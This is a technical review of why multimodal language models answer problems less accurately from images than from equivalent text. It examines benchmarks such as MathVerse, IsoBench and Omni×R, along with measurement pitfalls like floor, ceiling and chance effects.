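# The gap between image and text performance in multimodal models, from LLaVA to models that re-inspect images

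## What the image-versus-text gap is and how it is measured

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Two early examples, OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open-source LLaVA, drew wide attention in 2023. People give these models photographs, charts, scanned pages and geometry diagrams. When researchers pose the same problem once as text and once as a picture containing the same facts, the model usually answers the picture version less accurately. The difference between the two scores is the image-text gap. Much of the research on it is about whether the loss happens in perception (getting the facts out of the picture) or in the reasoning that follows.

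Many papers call this difference the "modality gap", a phrase with an older and separate meaning. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions by turning both into vectors, called embeddings, in one shared space. The picture and caption embeddings still tend to sit in different regions of that space, and researchers working on CLIP call this separation the "modality gap". It concerns distances between embeddings, whereas the image-text gap concerns whether a model's answers are right. Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokenSwap* that the CLIP definition does not carry over naturally to models that learn by predicting the next token.

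### How an image reaches the language model

A tokenizer cuts typed text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model looks up a learned vector for each token, and the language model processes the resulting sequence.

An image passes through two more networks before it reaches the language model. A vision encoder, in most current models a vision transformer, divides the image into small patches and computes vectors that describe them. A projector then converts those vectors into a form the language model can take as input. The resulting visual tokens join the text tokens in one sequence, and the same layers process both.

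The language model has usually learned from an enormous amount of text before a vision encoder is attached, and its reasoning ability comes largely from that stage. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of matched text and image problems, describes the passage through the encoder and projector as noisy, so facts about the image are lost. For instance, models reported nonexistent connections in drawings of networks when a patch boundary fell near the point where two lines crossed. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) argues for a different kind of loss, in which the facts arrive intact but the visual tokens don't trigger the reasoning that equivalent text would.

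Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, observe that even strong models often encode a picture only once, before reasoning about it. If the encoder loses a small label, further reasoning in text cannot recover it. Some newer models can crop or enlarge part of the picture and feed the result back in, which this report calls visual re-inspection.

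### The gap in numbers

The image-text gap is a model's accuracy on the text version of a set of problems (T) minus its accuracy on the image version (I), in percentage points. Hua and colleagues also use a relative gap, (T − I) / T, which is the share of text accuracy lost when the problems are presented as images.

Neither formula takes guessing into account. On a four-option test a model that ignores the question still scores about 25. With c for this chance level, a chance-corrected gap is (T − I) / (T − c), or the share of above-chance text accuracy that the model loses. (Dividing by 100 − c instead would also correct for chance, but it would only rescale the plain gap and leave every model on a given test in the same order.)

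The table applies the formulas to two invented models and two real ones, the open-source InternVL2 models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The real models' scores come from Hua and colleagues, who used multiple-choice questions with four options.

| Model | Text | Image | Gap | Relative gap | Chance-corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 80 | 60 | 20 | 25% | 36% |
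| B (invented) | 30 | 25 | 5 | 17% | 100% |
| InternVL2-8B | 76.7 | 29.4 | 47.4 | 62% | over 90% |
| InternVL2-1B | 45.3 | 18.4 | 26.8 | 59% | over 100% |

Model B has the smaller gap by both of the usual measures, but its image score is at chance, so it has little room to fall further. This floor effect also occurs in practice. In the InternVL2 pair, the smaller model's gap is 20 points narrower, and its image score is below chance. The chance-corrected gap exposes the problem, but it is unreliable when T is close to c, because the formula then divides by a tiny number and small errors in the scores become large errors in the result. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error of a score near 30 is about 3 points, so B's text score might itself be little more than luck. It is sensible to conclude that the test cannot measure such a model's gap.

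Scores near 100 cause the opposite distortion, a ceiling effect, because a model that makes hardly any mistakes has little room to show a gap. Lau and colleagues gave Gemma4-31B-it, an open model from Google, two sets of problems as text and then the same problems as images. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 96.7 from text and 94.0 from images, a gap of 2.7 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 76.1 and 66.0, a gap of 10.1 points. The ceiling may not explain all of the difference between these gaps, since the subject matter also differs. However, MATH-500 had the larger proportional increase in errors. Moving from text to images multiplied Gemma's errors by about 1.8 on MATH-500 and by about 1.4 on GPQA Diamond.

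Test builders can reduce both distortions in advance. Tang and colleagues adjusted the wrong answer options in SEAM so that problems were neither too easy nor impossibly hard. In chess evaluation questions, for example, the wrong options differ from the true evaluation by a set amount.

A model with a gap of zero may also solve different problems in each version. Tang and colleagues therefore count how often the text answer and the image answer agree, and compare the count with the agreement expected by chance. If a model is right with probability p in each version, otherwise chooses at random among three wrong options, and answers the two versions independently, the expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)²/3. At p = 0.5, the gap is zero, but the answers are expected to agree on only one problem in three.

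### Kinds of paired test

These measures all assume a paired test, in which the text and the image contain the same information needed to answer the question. Researchers have built these pairs in several ways, and the method affects what the gap means.

The simplest way to present the same problem as both text and image is to render the text as an image, usually in black on white. The two versions are almost automatically equivalent because the words and symbols are identical, and any text benchmark can be converted this way. The method is suited to testing how well a model reads and what it does after reading. It reveals little about how the model handles shapes, positions or spatial relations, so Tang and colleagues regard it as mainly a test of symbol recognition. The results also depend on typography. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) changed only the font and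 saw accuracy move by up to 47 points, with a handwriting font lowering it the most. They also tested images of real documents and found that almost every model answered questions about scientific papers better from the original PDF pages than from plain text. A large gap on synthetic renderings may therefore arise partly because the images are unlike those in the model's training data.

Formally equivalent representations avoid the dependence on letters. A chess position can appear as a picture of the board or as a line of notation, a molecule as a structural diagram or a string of characters, a melody as sheet music or a plain-text code, and a network as a drawing or a table of ones and zeros. Software converts one into the other. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the versions isomorphic in *IsoBench*, an early collection of such problems, meaning that ideally each can be turned into the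 other without loss. The model has to interpret a layout, so these problems test visual understanding that rendered text does not. Appearance also seems to matter less, at least for the changes that Tang and colleagues tried. Changing the image's resolution, converting it to greyscale and rotating it by 180 degrees moved accuracy by about 3 points at most.

The image and text versions of a task are not always exactly equivalent. The standard chess notation, FEN, records whether a player may still castle, which a picture of the board does not always show. The choice of notation can also determine whether the gap is positive or negative. In Fu and colleagues' data, GPT-4 Turbo identified the outcome of a finished chess game 54.3% of the time from a picture of the board, 50.4% from FEN, and 85.7% from PGN, which records the game move by move. The gap is therefore −3.9 points with FEN and +31.4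 with PGN. The PGN comparison is hardly fair, though, because a list of moves contains more information than the final position.

Tokenizers cut chemical strings into fragments with no chemical meaning and fuse two adjacent pawns into one token, and Tang and colleagues think this lowers text scores. A small gap between image and text scores in chess or chemistry may therefore reflect poor handling of the notation rather than good image perception. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. When they split the chess notation by hand for one large model, its accuracy went from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that the model's unfamiliarity with the new splitting cancelled out the benefit.

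Ordinary figures, such as a diagram in a physics question, have no formal notation, so someone has to describe them in words. These image-text pairs come closest to how people use multimodal models, but they are also the hardest to keep fair, because the writer must decide what matters in the figure, and that decision can be a good part of the solution. Fu and colleagues first had GPT-4 write the descriptions, but it often added reasoning and outside knowledge, which inflated the text scores. One of the researchers then wrote them by hand, taking care to include only what the figure showed. Even a careful description can make the problem easier by leaving out clutter that the model would have to search through in the image.

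TokenSwap, a method from Hua and colleagues, keeps most of the question as text but replaces individual words with pictures. For example, a photograph-like image of a gas tank replaces the words "gas tank". This tests whether a model can recognise everyday things and use them within a sentence, but not whether it can read a diagram or a dense page. A picture of a gas tank also shows one particular tank rather than the general concept, and some pictures don't clearly convey the intended meaning. Two people tried to pick the intended concept from four options for each of 213 sampled pictures, and were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. A few percentage points of the measured gap may therefore be due to the pictures rather than the models.

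### Controls that look for the cause

A paired test establishes that a gap exists. To find its cause, researchers insert a step between text and image. In the transcribe-then-solve control, the model first writes down what the image contains and then, in a fresh query, solves the problem from that transcript alone. With R for its accuracy under this control, the gap splits into two parts:

T − I = (T − R) + (R − I)

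The gap between a model's score on the original text (T) and its score on the image (I) is the sum of two terms, T − R and R − I, where R is its score when it works from its own transcript of the image. T − R is the drop in score when the transcript replaces the original text, and R − I is the further drop when the model works from the image directly. R would fall to about the level of I if reading errors explained the whole gap, and would stay near T if the model read the image well but failed at a later step.

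The parts of the split always add up, but interpreting them takes more care, as three sets of scores show. The first set comes from Lau and colleagues, and the other two come from Sun and colleagues, who used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Model and problems | Text (T) | Transcript (R) | Image (I) | Gap | T − R | R − I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MATH-500 | 75.53 | 76.40 | 70.87 | 4.66 | −0.87 | 5.53 |
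| InternVL3-8B, GSM8K | 78.01 | 87.87 | 42.53 | 35.48 | −9.86 | 45.34 |
| GPT-5.2, GSM8K | 95.83 | 68.16 | 96.51 | −0.68 | 27.67 | −28.35 |

Qwen3-VL-8B fits the account of Lau and colleagues, who call R − I under these conditions a "reasoning-access gap". The model does as well from its transcript as from the original text, and the whole deficit appears when it solves from the image. InternVL3-8B scored almost 10 points higher from its own transcript than from the original problem. A transcript cannot contain more facts than its source, so something else must have helped, perhaps the wording or layout of the prompt. For GPT-5.2, the two terms are nearly 28 points each in opposite directions, so they cancel and leave practically no gap. The model could clearly read the problems, since it solved 96.51% of them from the image, so the fault probably lies in the two-step procedure itself.

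Another difficulty is that R measures how well a model reads when reading is its only task. A model might copy a formula perfectly when told to copy it but read it carelessly when told to solve the problem. R − I would then include some perception errors. Transcription and solving also have to be separate queries. When Sun and colleagues asked for both in a single response, InternVL3-8B scored zero on GSM8K. With diagrams, a transcript may lose layout that is hard to put into words, and T − R then includes errors of description as well as perception.

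The share of wrong answers that come with a correct transcription is weaker evidence for Lau and colleagues' conclusion than the transcript scores are. They report that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong image answers on MATH-500 came with a correct transcription, but the model transcribed almost 97% of all the problems correctly, so a high share was to be expected. At its text accuracy, the model would have failed about 122 of the 500 problems without any images, compared with the 144 it failed from images in that run. Wrong answers were also much more common after a faulty transcription (11 of 16) than after a correct one (133 of 484).

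Other controls rule out side effects of the images themselves. Pictures add many tokens, and the extra length alone might lower accuracy. Hua and colleagues restored the original text and put plain white pictures in front of it. All nine models they checked stayed within 1 point of their text-only accuracy. They also replaced each photograph-like picture with a picture of the written word, which separates the accuracy lost in recognising a thing from the accuracy lost in reading a word from pixels.

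A reasoning model is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long step-by-step text before it answers. The cleanest available way to measure how this training affects the gap is to compare siblings, two releases of similar size from one family where only one had the training. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B has a gap of 18.4 points on TokenSwap's questions, and its "Thinking" sibling has a gap of 10.9. Siblings share far more than two models from different companies do, but developers may change the training data along with the method. The text score also rises, from 70.7 to 88.9 here, which puts it closer to the maximum. And we can't tell from a narrower gap whether the reasoning model perceives more or only uses the same perception better. To test that, we need separate questions that require sight and almost no reasoning.

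Models that re-inspect images need one more comparison, between tool-free accuracy, the score when the model must answer from the original image, and tool-available accuracy, the score when it may also crop and zoom. Ma and colleagues measure both on the same saved copy of a model, before and after training with the tools. Suppose that training raises tool-free accuracy from 60 to 70 and tool-available accuracy from 58 to 71. Of the 13-point gain in tool-available accuracy, 10 points also appear without the tools, and the other 3 come from the change in the tools' net effect, from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Readers who saw only the tool-available scores might credit all 13 points to zooming. Ma and colleagues caution that the tool-free score is a practical reference point and not a pure measure of ability without tools, because practice with the tools may have changed how the model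 answers when they are absent.

### Comparing gaps across tests and years

A trend line drawn through gaps from different tests in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would mean very little, because a model's gap can depend heavily on the test. Eight models have scores on both SEAM and TokenSwap's questions. According to Hua and colleagues, the two tests rank these models similarly on text accuracy (a correlation of 0.81) and image accuracy (0.91), but the correlation between the gaps is −0.03. Eight models allow only a rough estimate, but individual models can also have very different gaps on the two tests. InternVL2.5-78B has a gap of 3.4 points on SEAM and 32.0 on TokenSwap's questions. Plotting these two results by year of publication would suggest that the gap had grown almost tenfold, even though both came from the same model.

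The tests differ in the visual skills they require, their chance levels and their typography. TokenSwap also kept only questions that Gemini-2.0-Flash, a Google model, answered correctly from text, which is likely to raise other models' text scores too.

To show that the gap has really shrunk, older and newer models have to be compared on the same test, with the same pictures and prompts, and with scores well away from chance and from 100. The change in the gap should exceed sampling error, and the image score should have risen towards the text score, because a gap can also narrow when a model gets worse. Lau and colleagues tested Vision-SR1, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with additional training for visual reasoning, on MATH-500. Its gap was 3.9 points, compared with 5.5 for the original, but its text score had fallen from 63.8 to 38.0 and its image score from 58.3 to 34.1.

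The improvement should also appear in more than one kind of paired test, because developers can train a model for a particular format. When Hua and colleagues trained a model on pictures of written words, its accuracy at reading them rose from 90.0% to 92.7%, but its accuracy on questions with pictures of objects fell from 44.7% to 43.9%.

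## LLaVA-style models and GPT-4V on the first paired tests, 2023 to early 2024

Two tests that appeared in early 2024 were the first broad comparisons of how models perform on matched text and image problems. Developers have since replaced all the models involved, and other researchers have rerun both tests on newer ones. The original scores are still the baseline for any claim that the image-text gap has shrunk, and the dispute about the gap's cause began with them.

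LLaVA and similar open models combined an existing vision encoder, usually CLIP's, with a language model from the LLaMA family. The encoder stayed frozen during training while the language model learned to use its output. LLaVA-1.5, released in October 2023, used Vicuna, a language model with 13 billion parameters. OpenAI released GPT-4V in September 2023. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclosed little about how their models process images.

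The two tests work differently. MathVerse moves a problem step by step from the text into the diagram, while IsoBench presents the same problem in several equivalent notations, one of them a picture. (At around the same time, other researchers gave GPT-4V abstract puzzles as text and as images.)

### From the text into the diagram

In *MATHVERSE*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) suspected that the questions in existing visual math tests repeated so much of what the diagrams showed that a model could answer them without using the diagrams. To check, they took 120 problems from three tests and deleted the repeated words. Most models' accuracy fell sharply, to below what they had scored from the full text with no diagram.

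MathVerse contains 2,612 high-school problems in plane geometry, solid geometry and functions, and divides the text of each into three kinds of information. Descriptive information is directly visible in the diagram, such as which lines are diameters. Implicit properties are relations that take a closer look to see, such as two lines being parallel. Essential conditions are the measurements and formulas needed to solve the problem. Annotators used these categories to write six versions of every problem. The published scores come from a subset of 788 problems, or 4,728 items across the six versions.

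The table shows one geometry problem in its six versions, without the answer options.

| Version | Typed text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | AB and CD are diameters of circle O; DE is parallel to AB; arc DE is 50°; find angle BOC | Diagram |
| Text-lite | DE is parallel to AB; arc DE is 50°; find angle BOC | Diagram |
| Vision-intensive | Arc DE is 50°; find angle BOC | Diagram |
| Vision-dominant | DE is parallel to AB; find angle BOC | Diagram with 50° marked on it |
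| Vision-only | Nothing about the problem | Diagram with 50° marked and the rest of the question printed on it |
| Text-only | Same as text-dominant | None |

The text-only version of this problem is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether D or E is nearer to A. Angle BOC is 65° if D is nearer and 115° if E is nearer. The answer options might, however, make clear which is intended. The text in MathVerse sometimes omits a fact that the diagram supplies, so the benchmark is not a strict paired test.

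The next table gives plain accuracy, the percentage of final answers that were right. GPT-4V's scores come from the conference version of the paper by Zhang and Jiang, and LLaVA-1.5's come from the *MathVerse* website. Ten college students provided the human scores. Random guessing scores 12.4%.

| Version | GPT-4V | LLaVA-1.5 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | 54.7 | 8.8 | 71.2 |
| Text-lite | 41.4 | 7.6 | 70.9 |
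| Vision-intensive | 34.9 | 7.4 | 61.4 |
| Vision-dominant | 34.4 | 7.4 | 68.3 |
| Vision-only | 31.6 | 6.9 | 66.7 |
| Text-only | 48.7 | 11.5 | 41.7 |

The preprint gives two different text-only scores for GPT-4V. Its prose gives 41.1, which it wrongly describes as higher than the students' 41.7, while its table gives 46.1. The conference version gives 48.7.

On MathVerse, GPT-4V's score fell 13.3 points when annotators deleted descriptive facts, such as which lines are diameters, from the text-dominant questions to make the text-lite version. Students' scores fell only 0.3 points, so the diagrams must have shown those facts clearly. This is the clearest evidence in MathVerse that GPT-4V had a perception problem. But GPT-4V did get some information from the diagrams, since it scored 41.4 on the text-lite questions, while the language-only GPT-4 scored 20.7 on them without diagrams.

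Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are moderately good at seeing implicit properties in a diagram but worse at reading measurements off it, because most lose little when only the implicit properties are removed from the text. GPT-4V doesn't fit that contrast, since it scored 6.5 points lower on the vision-intensive version than on text-lite and 7.0 points lower on the vision-dominant one. Students' scores fell by 9.5 and 2.6 points on the same versions. A drawing can't prove that two lines are exactly parallel, so removing such properties from the text may take away necessary information as well as test perception.

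GPT-4V scored 23.1 points higher on the text-dominant version than on the vision-only version, but the text-dominant version also includes a diagram. The text-only and vision-only versions are closer to a true pair, and the gap between them is 17.1 points. That is probably an underestimate. Students scored 25 points higher on the vision-only version than on the text-only one, which suggests that the text leaves out information shown in the diagrams. With complete descriptions, GPT-4V's text-only score would likely have been higher.

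### Models that did better without the diagram

MathVerse's best-known result is that some models scored higher when the researchers removed the diagram and left the full text. This result depends on a second scoring method, in which GPT-4 picks out the key steps in a model's response and GPT-4V marks each one right or wrong. The score is 0.7 times the share of correct steps, plus 0.3 if the final answer is right.

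In one example, Qwen-VL-Max, a model from Alibaba, set up the wrong equation but still reached the right answer. Two of its six steps were correct, counting the answer itself, so it scored 0.7 × 0.33 + 0.3 = 0.53. In another, it got four of six steps right but misjudged which side of a line was shaded, and scored 0.47. The first response scored higher, but by much less than it would have under plain accuracy. GPT-4V reached the right answer through partly or entirely wrong reasoning on 15.3% of the text-dominant problems.

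GPT-4V graded the responses even though its own ability to read images was being tested, which is an obvious weakness. It sometimes misread graphs of functions, so the researchers gave it written notes on what those graphs showed.

Removing the diagram raised Qwen-VL-Max's step score by 5.1 points and that of InternLM-XComposer2, an open model, by 5.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor visual encoding. The model misreads the diagram, and the error spoils reasoning that would have succeeded from the text. In their example, Gemini-Pro, a Google model, correctly answered from the text whether a curve has an inverse function. When it also had the graph, it wrongly stated that the curve reached the same height at x = 4 and x = −4, and gave the wrong answer.

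The example is convincing, but the averages are less so, because they changed between the preprint and the conference version.

| Model | Version of the paper | Step score, with → without diagram | Accuracy, with → without diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | Preprint | 42.8 → 47.9 | 30.3 → 32.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | Conference | 45.4 → 46.1 | 30.7 → 28.9 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | Preprint | 36.9 → 42.5 | 20.2 → 24.5 |
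| InternLM-XComposer2 | Conference | 35.8 → 39.0 | 22.3 → 16.5 |

In the conference version, Qwen-VL-Max's gain on the step score almost disappears, and both models have lower accuracy without the diagram. On 788 problems, the standard error of a score near 30 is about 1.6 points, so Qwen-VL-Max's changes in accuracy, up or down, could be noise. The conference abstract of *MathVerse* reports gains of more than 5 points for two other models, Gemini-Pro and SPHINX-MoE. The paper's tables don't support this, since Gemini-Pro gains 2.1 points on the step score and SPHINX-MoE loses 1.2.

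Some models may still have done better without the diagram. Math-LLaVA rose from 21.2 to 35.7 without it, which is far outside sampling error. However, the conference tables seem to have swapped the two kinds of score for several open models, so it is unclear which kind this is. It is safer to conclude that the diagrams gave many of these models little help. Removing the diagram changed Qwen-VL-Max's accuracy by no more than 2 points, whereas GPT-4V lost 6 points.

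Zhang and colleagues also sorted GPT-4V's mistakes by type. Misreading the diagram was the most common, especially in the vision-dominant and vision-only versions. Faulty reasoning also accounted for a considerable share, while missing mathematical knowledge accounted for very few. This supports their diagnosis, though the analysis was based on GPT-4V's marking of its own answers.

### IsoBench's equivalent versions

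IsoBench, by Fu and colleagues, is broader. It has 1,887 problems: 896 on mathematical functions, 457 on chess, 384 on graph algorithms (problems about networks of points and lines) and 150 in physics and chemistry. The overall score weights the four subjects equally, so the 150 science questions count as much as the 896 on functions. Random guessing would score 33.9 overall, and the last column of the table corrects for this.

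| Model | Text | Image | Gap | Chance-corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 72.0 | 43.3 | 28.7 | 75% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.9 | 50.2 | 18.7 | 53% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 55.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 | 69% |

All three models did much better when the problems were given as text than as images. Gemini had the smallest gap in points, but only because its text score was lower to begin with. After the correction for chance, GPT-4 Turbo retained the largest share of its text performance on the image versions.

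Fu and colleagues widened these gaps by using the text format each model did best with in each subject. Most subjects had two or three text formats, such as a formula and computer code for functions, but only one image format. Averaging the text formats within each subject would reduce the gap to about 26 points for Claude 3 Opus, 14 for GPT-4 Turbo and 10 for Gemini. Choosing the best format is defensible, since an awkward notation shouldn't count against a model's ability with text.

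A smaller error understates the gap. In the summary of results, the science image score averages physics and chemistry, but the text score includes only physics. Chemistry text scores were higher than physics text scores, so including them would widen the gap by about 1 point for GPT-4 Turbo and 2 points for Gemini.

Some of the gaps may also reflect differences between two releases of a model. Fu and colleagues list two releases each of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini, one of each pair a "vision" release. If they gave the text problems to one release and the image problems to the other, as the names suggest, those gaps include any other differences between the releases. They list only one release of Claude 3 Opus, so its gap doesn't have this problem.

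#### Counting breakpoints

The most extreme result comes from a task that looks trivial, counting the breakpoints in a line made of straight segments. A breakpoint is where the slope changes suddenly, and there are always two or three. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5.9% from the picture, 86.7% from the formula and 96.1% from code. Gemini scored 1.2% from the picture and 100% from both the formula and code. Claude 3 Opus scored 31.7% from the picture, 98.4% from the formula and 90.2% from code.

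The correct answer is always two or three, so chance is nominally 50%, but the sample prompt doesn't limit the answer to those numbers, and a model could do far worse than chance by giving others. In a sample response, Claude answered two, putting one breakpoint at x = 0, where there was none, and another at about x = 5. The function had three, at x = −9.53, 1.47 and 5.16.

These models clearly failed on the picture, but the text version was also unusually easy. The formula gives each segment its own row, so a model can count the rows and subtract one. Although both versions contain the same information, the text already separates the segments, which was the hard part for the models in the picture.

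This task accounts for most of GPT-4 Turbo's gap in mathematics. Its gap is 29.7 points across the whole subject but about 6 points on the other two tasks, which ask whether a function is even, odd or neither, and whether it curves upwards (convex) or downwards (concave). Claude's gap is still about 36 points on those two tasks, compared with 44 across the subject.

#### Exceptions and floors

GPT-4 Turbo did better on convexity from images than from text, scoring 74.8% from plots and about 66% from either kind of text. When it had to find the maximum flow through a network, it scored 36.7% from a drawing of the network, which was higher than its 32.8% from a table of numbers but lower than its 56.3% from a story describing the same network.

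Text accuracy doesn't prove good reasoning either. Fu and colleagues present one of Claude's text answers on convexity as an example of correct reasoning. Claude correctly concluded that the function was convex, but it described the convex term −1.73 log(x) as concave and then argued that another term would outweigh it.

Some tasks were too hard to show a gap. On chess puzzles, no model found the best move more than 4.5% of the time in any format. When deciding whether two drawings or tables describe the same network, Claude scored 51.6% from images and at most 53.1% from text, where chance is 50%. Including these tasks lowers the average gap.

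### Why LLaVA-1.5's gap looks small

On MathVerse, LLaVA-1.5 scored 8.8% on the text-dominant version and 6.9% on the vision-only one, both below the 12.4% that random guessing would achieve. Because of this floor effect, its smaller drop (1.9 points, compared with GPT-4V's 23.1) is not evidence that it coped better with images.

The step score shows a larger drop for LLaVA-1.5, from 17.1 to 9.0. This score gives credit for correct steps before a wrong answer, so it can reflect ability that plain accuracy misses. However, it has no chance level, and with scores this low it is hard to tell how much of the drop is meaningful.

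Fu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 only on images, so IsoBench gives no gap between image and text performance for it. The model averaged 28.3%, again below chance. It scored exactly 50.0% on counting breakpoints, on deciding whether two points in a network are connected, and on comparing two networks. Each of these tasks has two possible answers in equal numbers, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Fu and colleagues noticed that open models tended to give a default answer whatever the problem was.

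With scores below chance on both tests, LLaVA-1.5 can't serve as the starting point for a trend in the gap.

### Two remedies

Fu and colleagues used four of their tasks to test two ways of helping models with images. IsoCombination puts the picture and every text version of a problem into one prompt. IsoScratchPad, an early form of the transcribe-then-solve control, has the model describe the picture and then work from that description.

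| Model and task | Image (I) | IsoScratchPad (R) | Best text (T) | IsoCombination | T − R | R − I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, maximum flow | 36.7 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 65.6 | 4.0 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, connectivity | 75.8 | 82.0 | 95.1 | 83.6 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, physics | 74.7 | 84.0 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, chemistry | 69.3 | 88.0 | 94.7 | 92.0 | 6.7 | 18.7 |
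| Claude 3 Opus, maximum flow | 12.5 | 22.7 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 50.7 | 10.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, connectivity | 53.1 | 63.3 | 94.5 | 85.2 | 31.2 | 10.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, physics | 70.7 | 78.7 | 89.3 | 88.0 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, chemistry | 72.0 | 73.3 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 17.4 | 1.3 |

Both remedies beat the image alone in every case, including the four with Gemini. IsoCombination's largest gain over the best single format was about 9 points, for GPT-4 Turbo on maximum flow. Its practical value is limited, since anyone who already has the text can send that instead. On connectivity, all three models did worse with the combined prompt than with the story alone, and Gemini fell from 75.0% to 52.3%. The picture may have distracted them, as in MathVerse, but so may the table of numbers also in the combined prompt.

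IsoScratchPad needs only the picture, and its results are more informative about the cause of the gap. On maximum flow, GPT-4 Turbo recovered most of its loss once it had written the network down. It could evidently read enough of the drawing, but it used what it read poorly when it worked directly from the image. Claude improved only from 12.5% to 22.7% when it used its own description of the same drawings, far short of the 73.4% it reached with the researchers' text. Most of Claude's loss came from reading the picture or putting the facts into words.

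The contrast holds fairly well across the four tasks. R − I is the larger part of the gap for GPT-4 Turbo on three of them, while T − R is the larger part for Claude on all four. Gemini resembles GPT-4 Turbo except on connectivity, where describing the network raised its score by less than 1 point. So by early 2024, models could already have similar gaps for different reasons.

The individual figures are rough. Physics and chemistry have 75 questions each, so GPT-4 Turbo's 9.3-point gain in physics amounts to seven questions. T is again the best text format, which can make the reading loss look bigger than it was. On connectivity, GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.0% from its own description, 13.1 points below its score from the story but slightly above the 80.5% it scored from the table of numbers, so the shortfall may have nothing to do with reading.

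Fu and colleagues reviewed responses by hand and found that the models had particular trouble counting and comparing quantities by eye. The models' descriptions also left out facts needed for the solution. For example, when asked which pair of magnets exerts the stronger force, Claude described the distance between the magnets but ignored their sizes.

### What the researchers blamed

Zhang and colleagues consider perception the main obstacle and call for stronger vision encoders designed for mathematics. Fu and colleagues also partly blame vision. In one chemistry question, two solutions each contained three green particles. GPT-4 answered correctly when given the text, but when given the picture, it wrote that one solution had more.

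Fu and colleagues doubt, however, that the encoder explains everything. Researchers have repeatedly found components that detect curves inside vision models, yet the multimodal models often failed to tell whether a simple curve bent upwards or downwards. Fu and colleagues suggest that the encoder may register such details and that they are lost when the image becomes visual tokens, but they did not look inside the models to test this hypothesis. GPT-4 Turbo's 74.8% on convexity suggests that not every model had this problem, though Claude scored 49.6%, about what guessing would produce.

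The language model is another suspected cause of the gap. Language models do better with text formats that were common in their training data, and pictures of problems may be less familiar input. The IsoBench results are consistent with this, since changing only the text notation could shift a score by tens of points.

Fu and colleagues also noted briefly that models responded more cursorily to images than to text. Models sometimes gave a bare answer to an image even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. If that happened often, some of the gap would come from models reasoning less about images, regardless of how well they perceived them. It would also help to explain why GPT-4 Turbo improved so much with IsoScratchPad, which converts the image problem to text before the model solves it.

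IsoBench gives only informal evidence for this and doesn't report how often it happened or how much shorter the answers were. The prompts may also have contributed. In both formats, the sample prompts for function problems ask for the answer before the explanation, so the written reasoning can't influence the answer. The image prompts repeat this instruction in their last line, while the text prompts end by asking for an answer and an explanation in separate fields. A fairer test would have used identical instructions and compared accuracy at similar response lengths.

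## Stronger general models before the reasoning models, late 2024 to 2025

Developers soon replaced LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4V with models that had newer vision encoders, accepted larger images and were trained on more of them. These models did better on both images and text, but sometimes improved more on text, so the image-text gap narrowed on some tests and widened on others. A new release usually changes the encoder, resolution, training data and language model together, so comparing two releases' scores can't show which change helped.

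### Questions drawn as pictures

In *Omni×R*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a program to turn questions from text benchmarks into images of black text on a white background. Their font couldn't display many mathematical symbols, so the program replaced those with LaTeX, a text notation for mathematics. They kept the instruction to think step by step as text.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with the questions as text and 79.5% with them as images. On GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, it scored 99.1% and 92.5%. The gaps are 16.0 and 6.6 points, but they understate the loss because the text scores are so close to 100%. The error rate with images was about 4.6 times the rate with text on ARC-Challenge and about 8 times on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues suspected that the model had seen both tests in training. If so, it could have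 recognised some questions after reading only part of them, which would make the gaps smaller.

Later models may have closed the gap on GSM8K. Sun and colleagues found practically none for GPT-5.2, although they used images they had made themselves. GSM8K is also too easy and too well known to show whether a model reads harder material as well from images as from text.

Chen and colleagues' main test used MMLU-Pro, a newer set of questions with ten options each. They sampled 100 questions from each of its 14 subjects and rendered them as images in two layouts. The compact layout ran the options together in one block of text, and the clearer layout put each option on its own line. They also ran a transcribe-then-solve control. The table gives the scores for the clearer layout.

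| Model | Text (T) | Transcript (R) | Image (I) | Gap | T − R | R − I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 66.9 | 65.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.5 | 73.5 | 64.6 | 12.9 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.6 | 61.7 | 52.1 | 20.5 | 10.9 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69.9 | 68.1 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 1.8 | 24.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.7 | 62.6 | 33.5 | 44.2 | 15.1 | 29.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.4 | 48.1 | 28.9 | 48.5 | 29.3 | 19.2 |

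The text scores are within 8 points of each other, while the image scores range from 28.9 to 65.5. GPT-4o solved the problems about as well from the picture as from its own transcript, and the 1.4-point difference is within sampling error for 1,400 questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash is the clearest case of a model losing accuracy after reading the problem. It did almost as well from its transcript as from the original text, but 24.5 points worse from the image.

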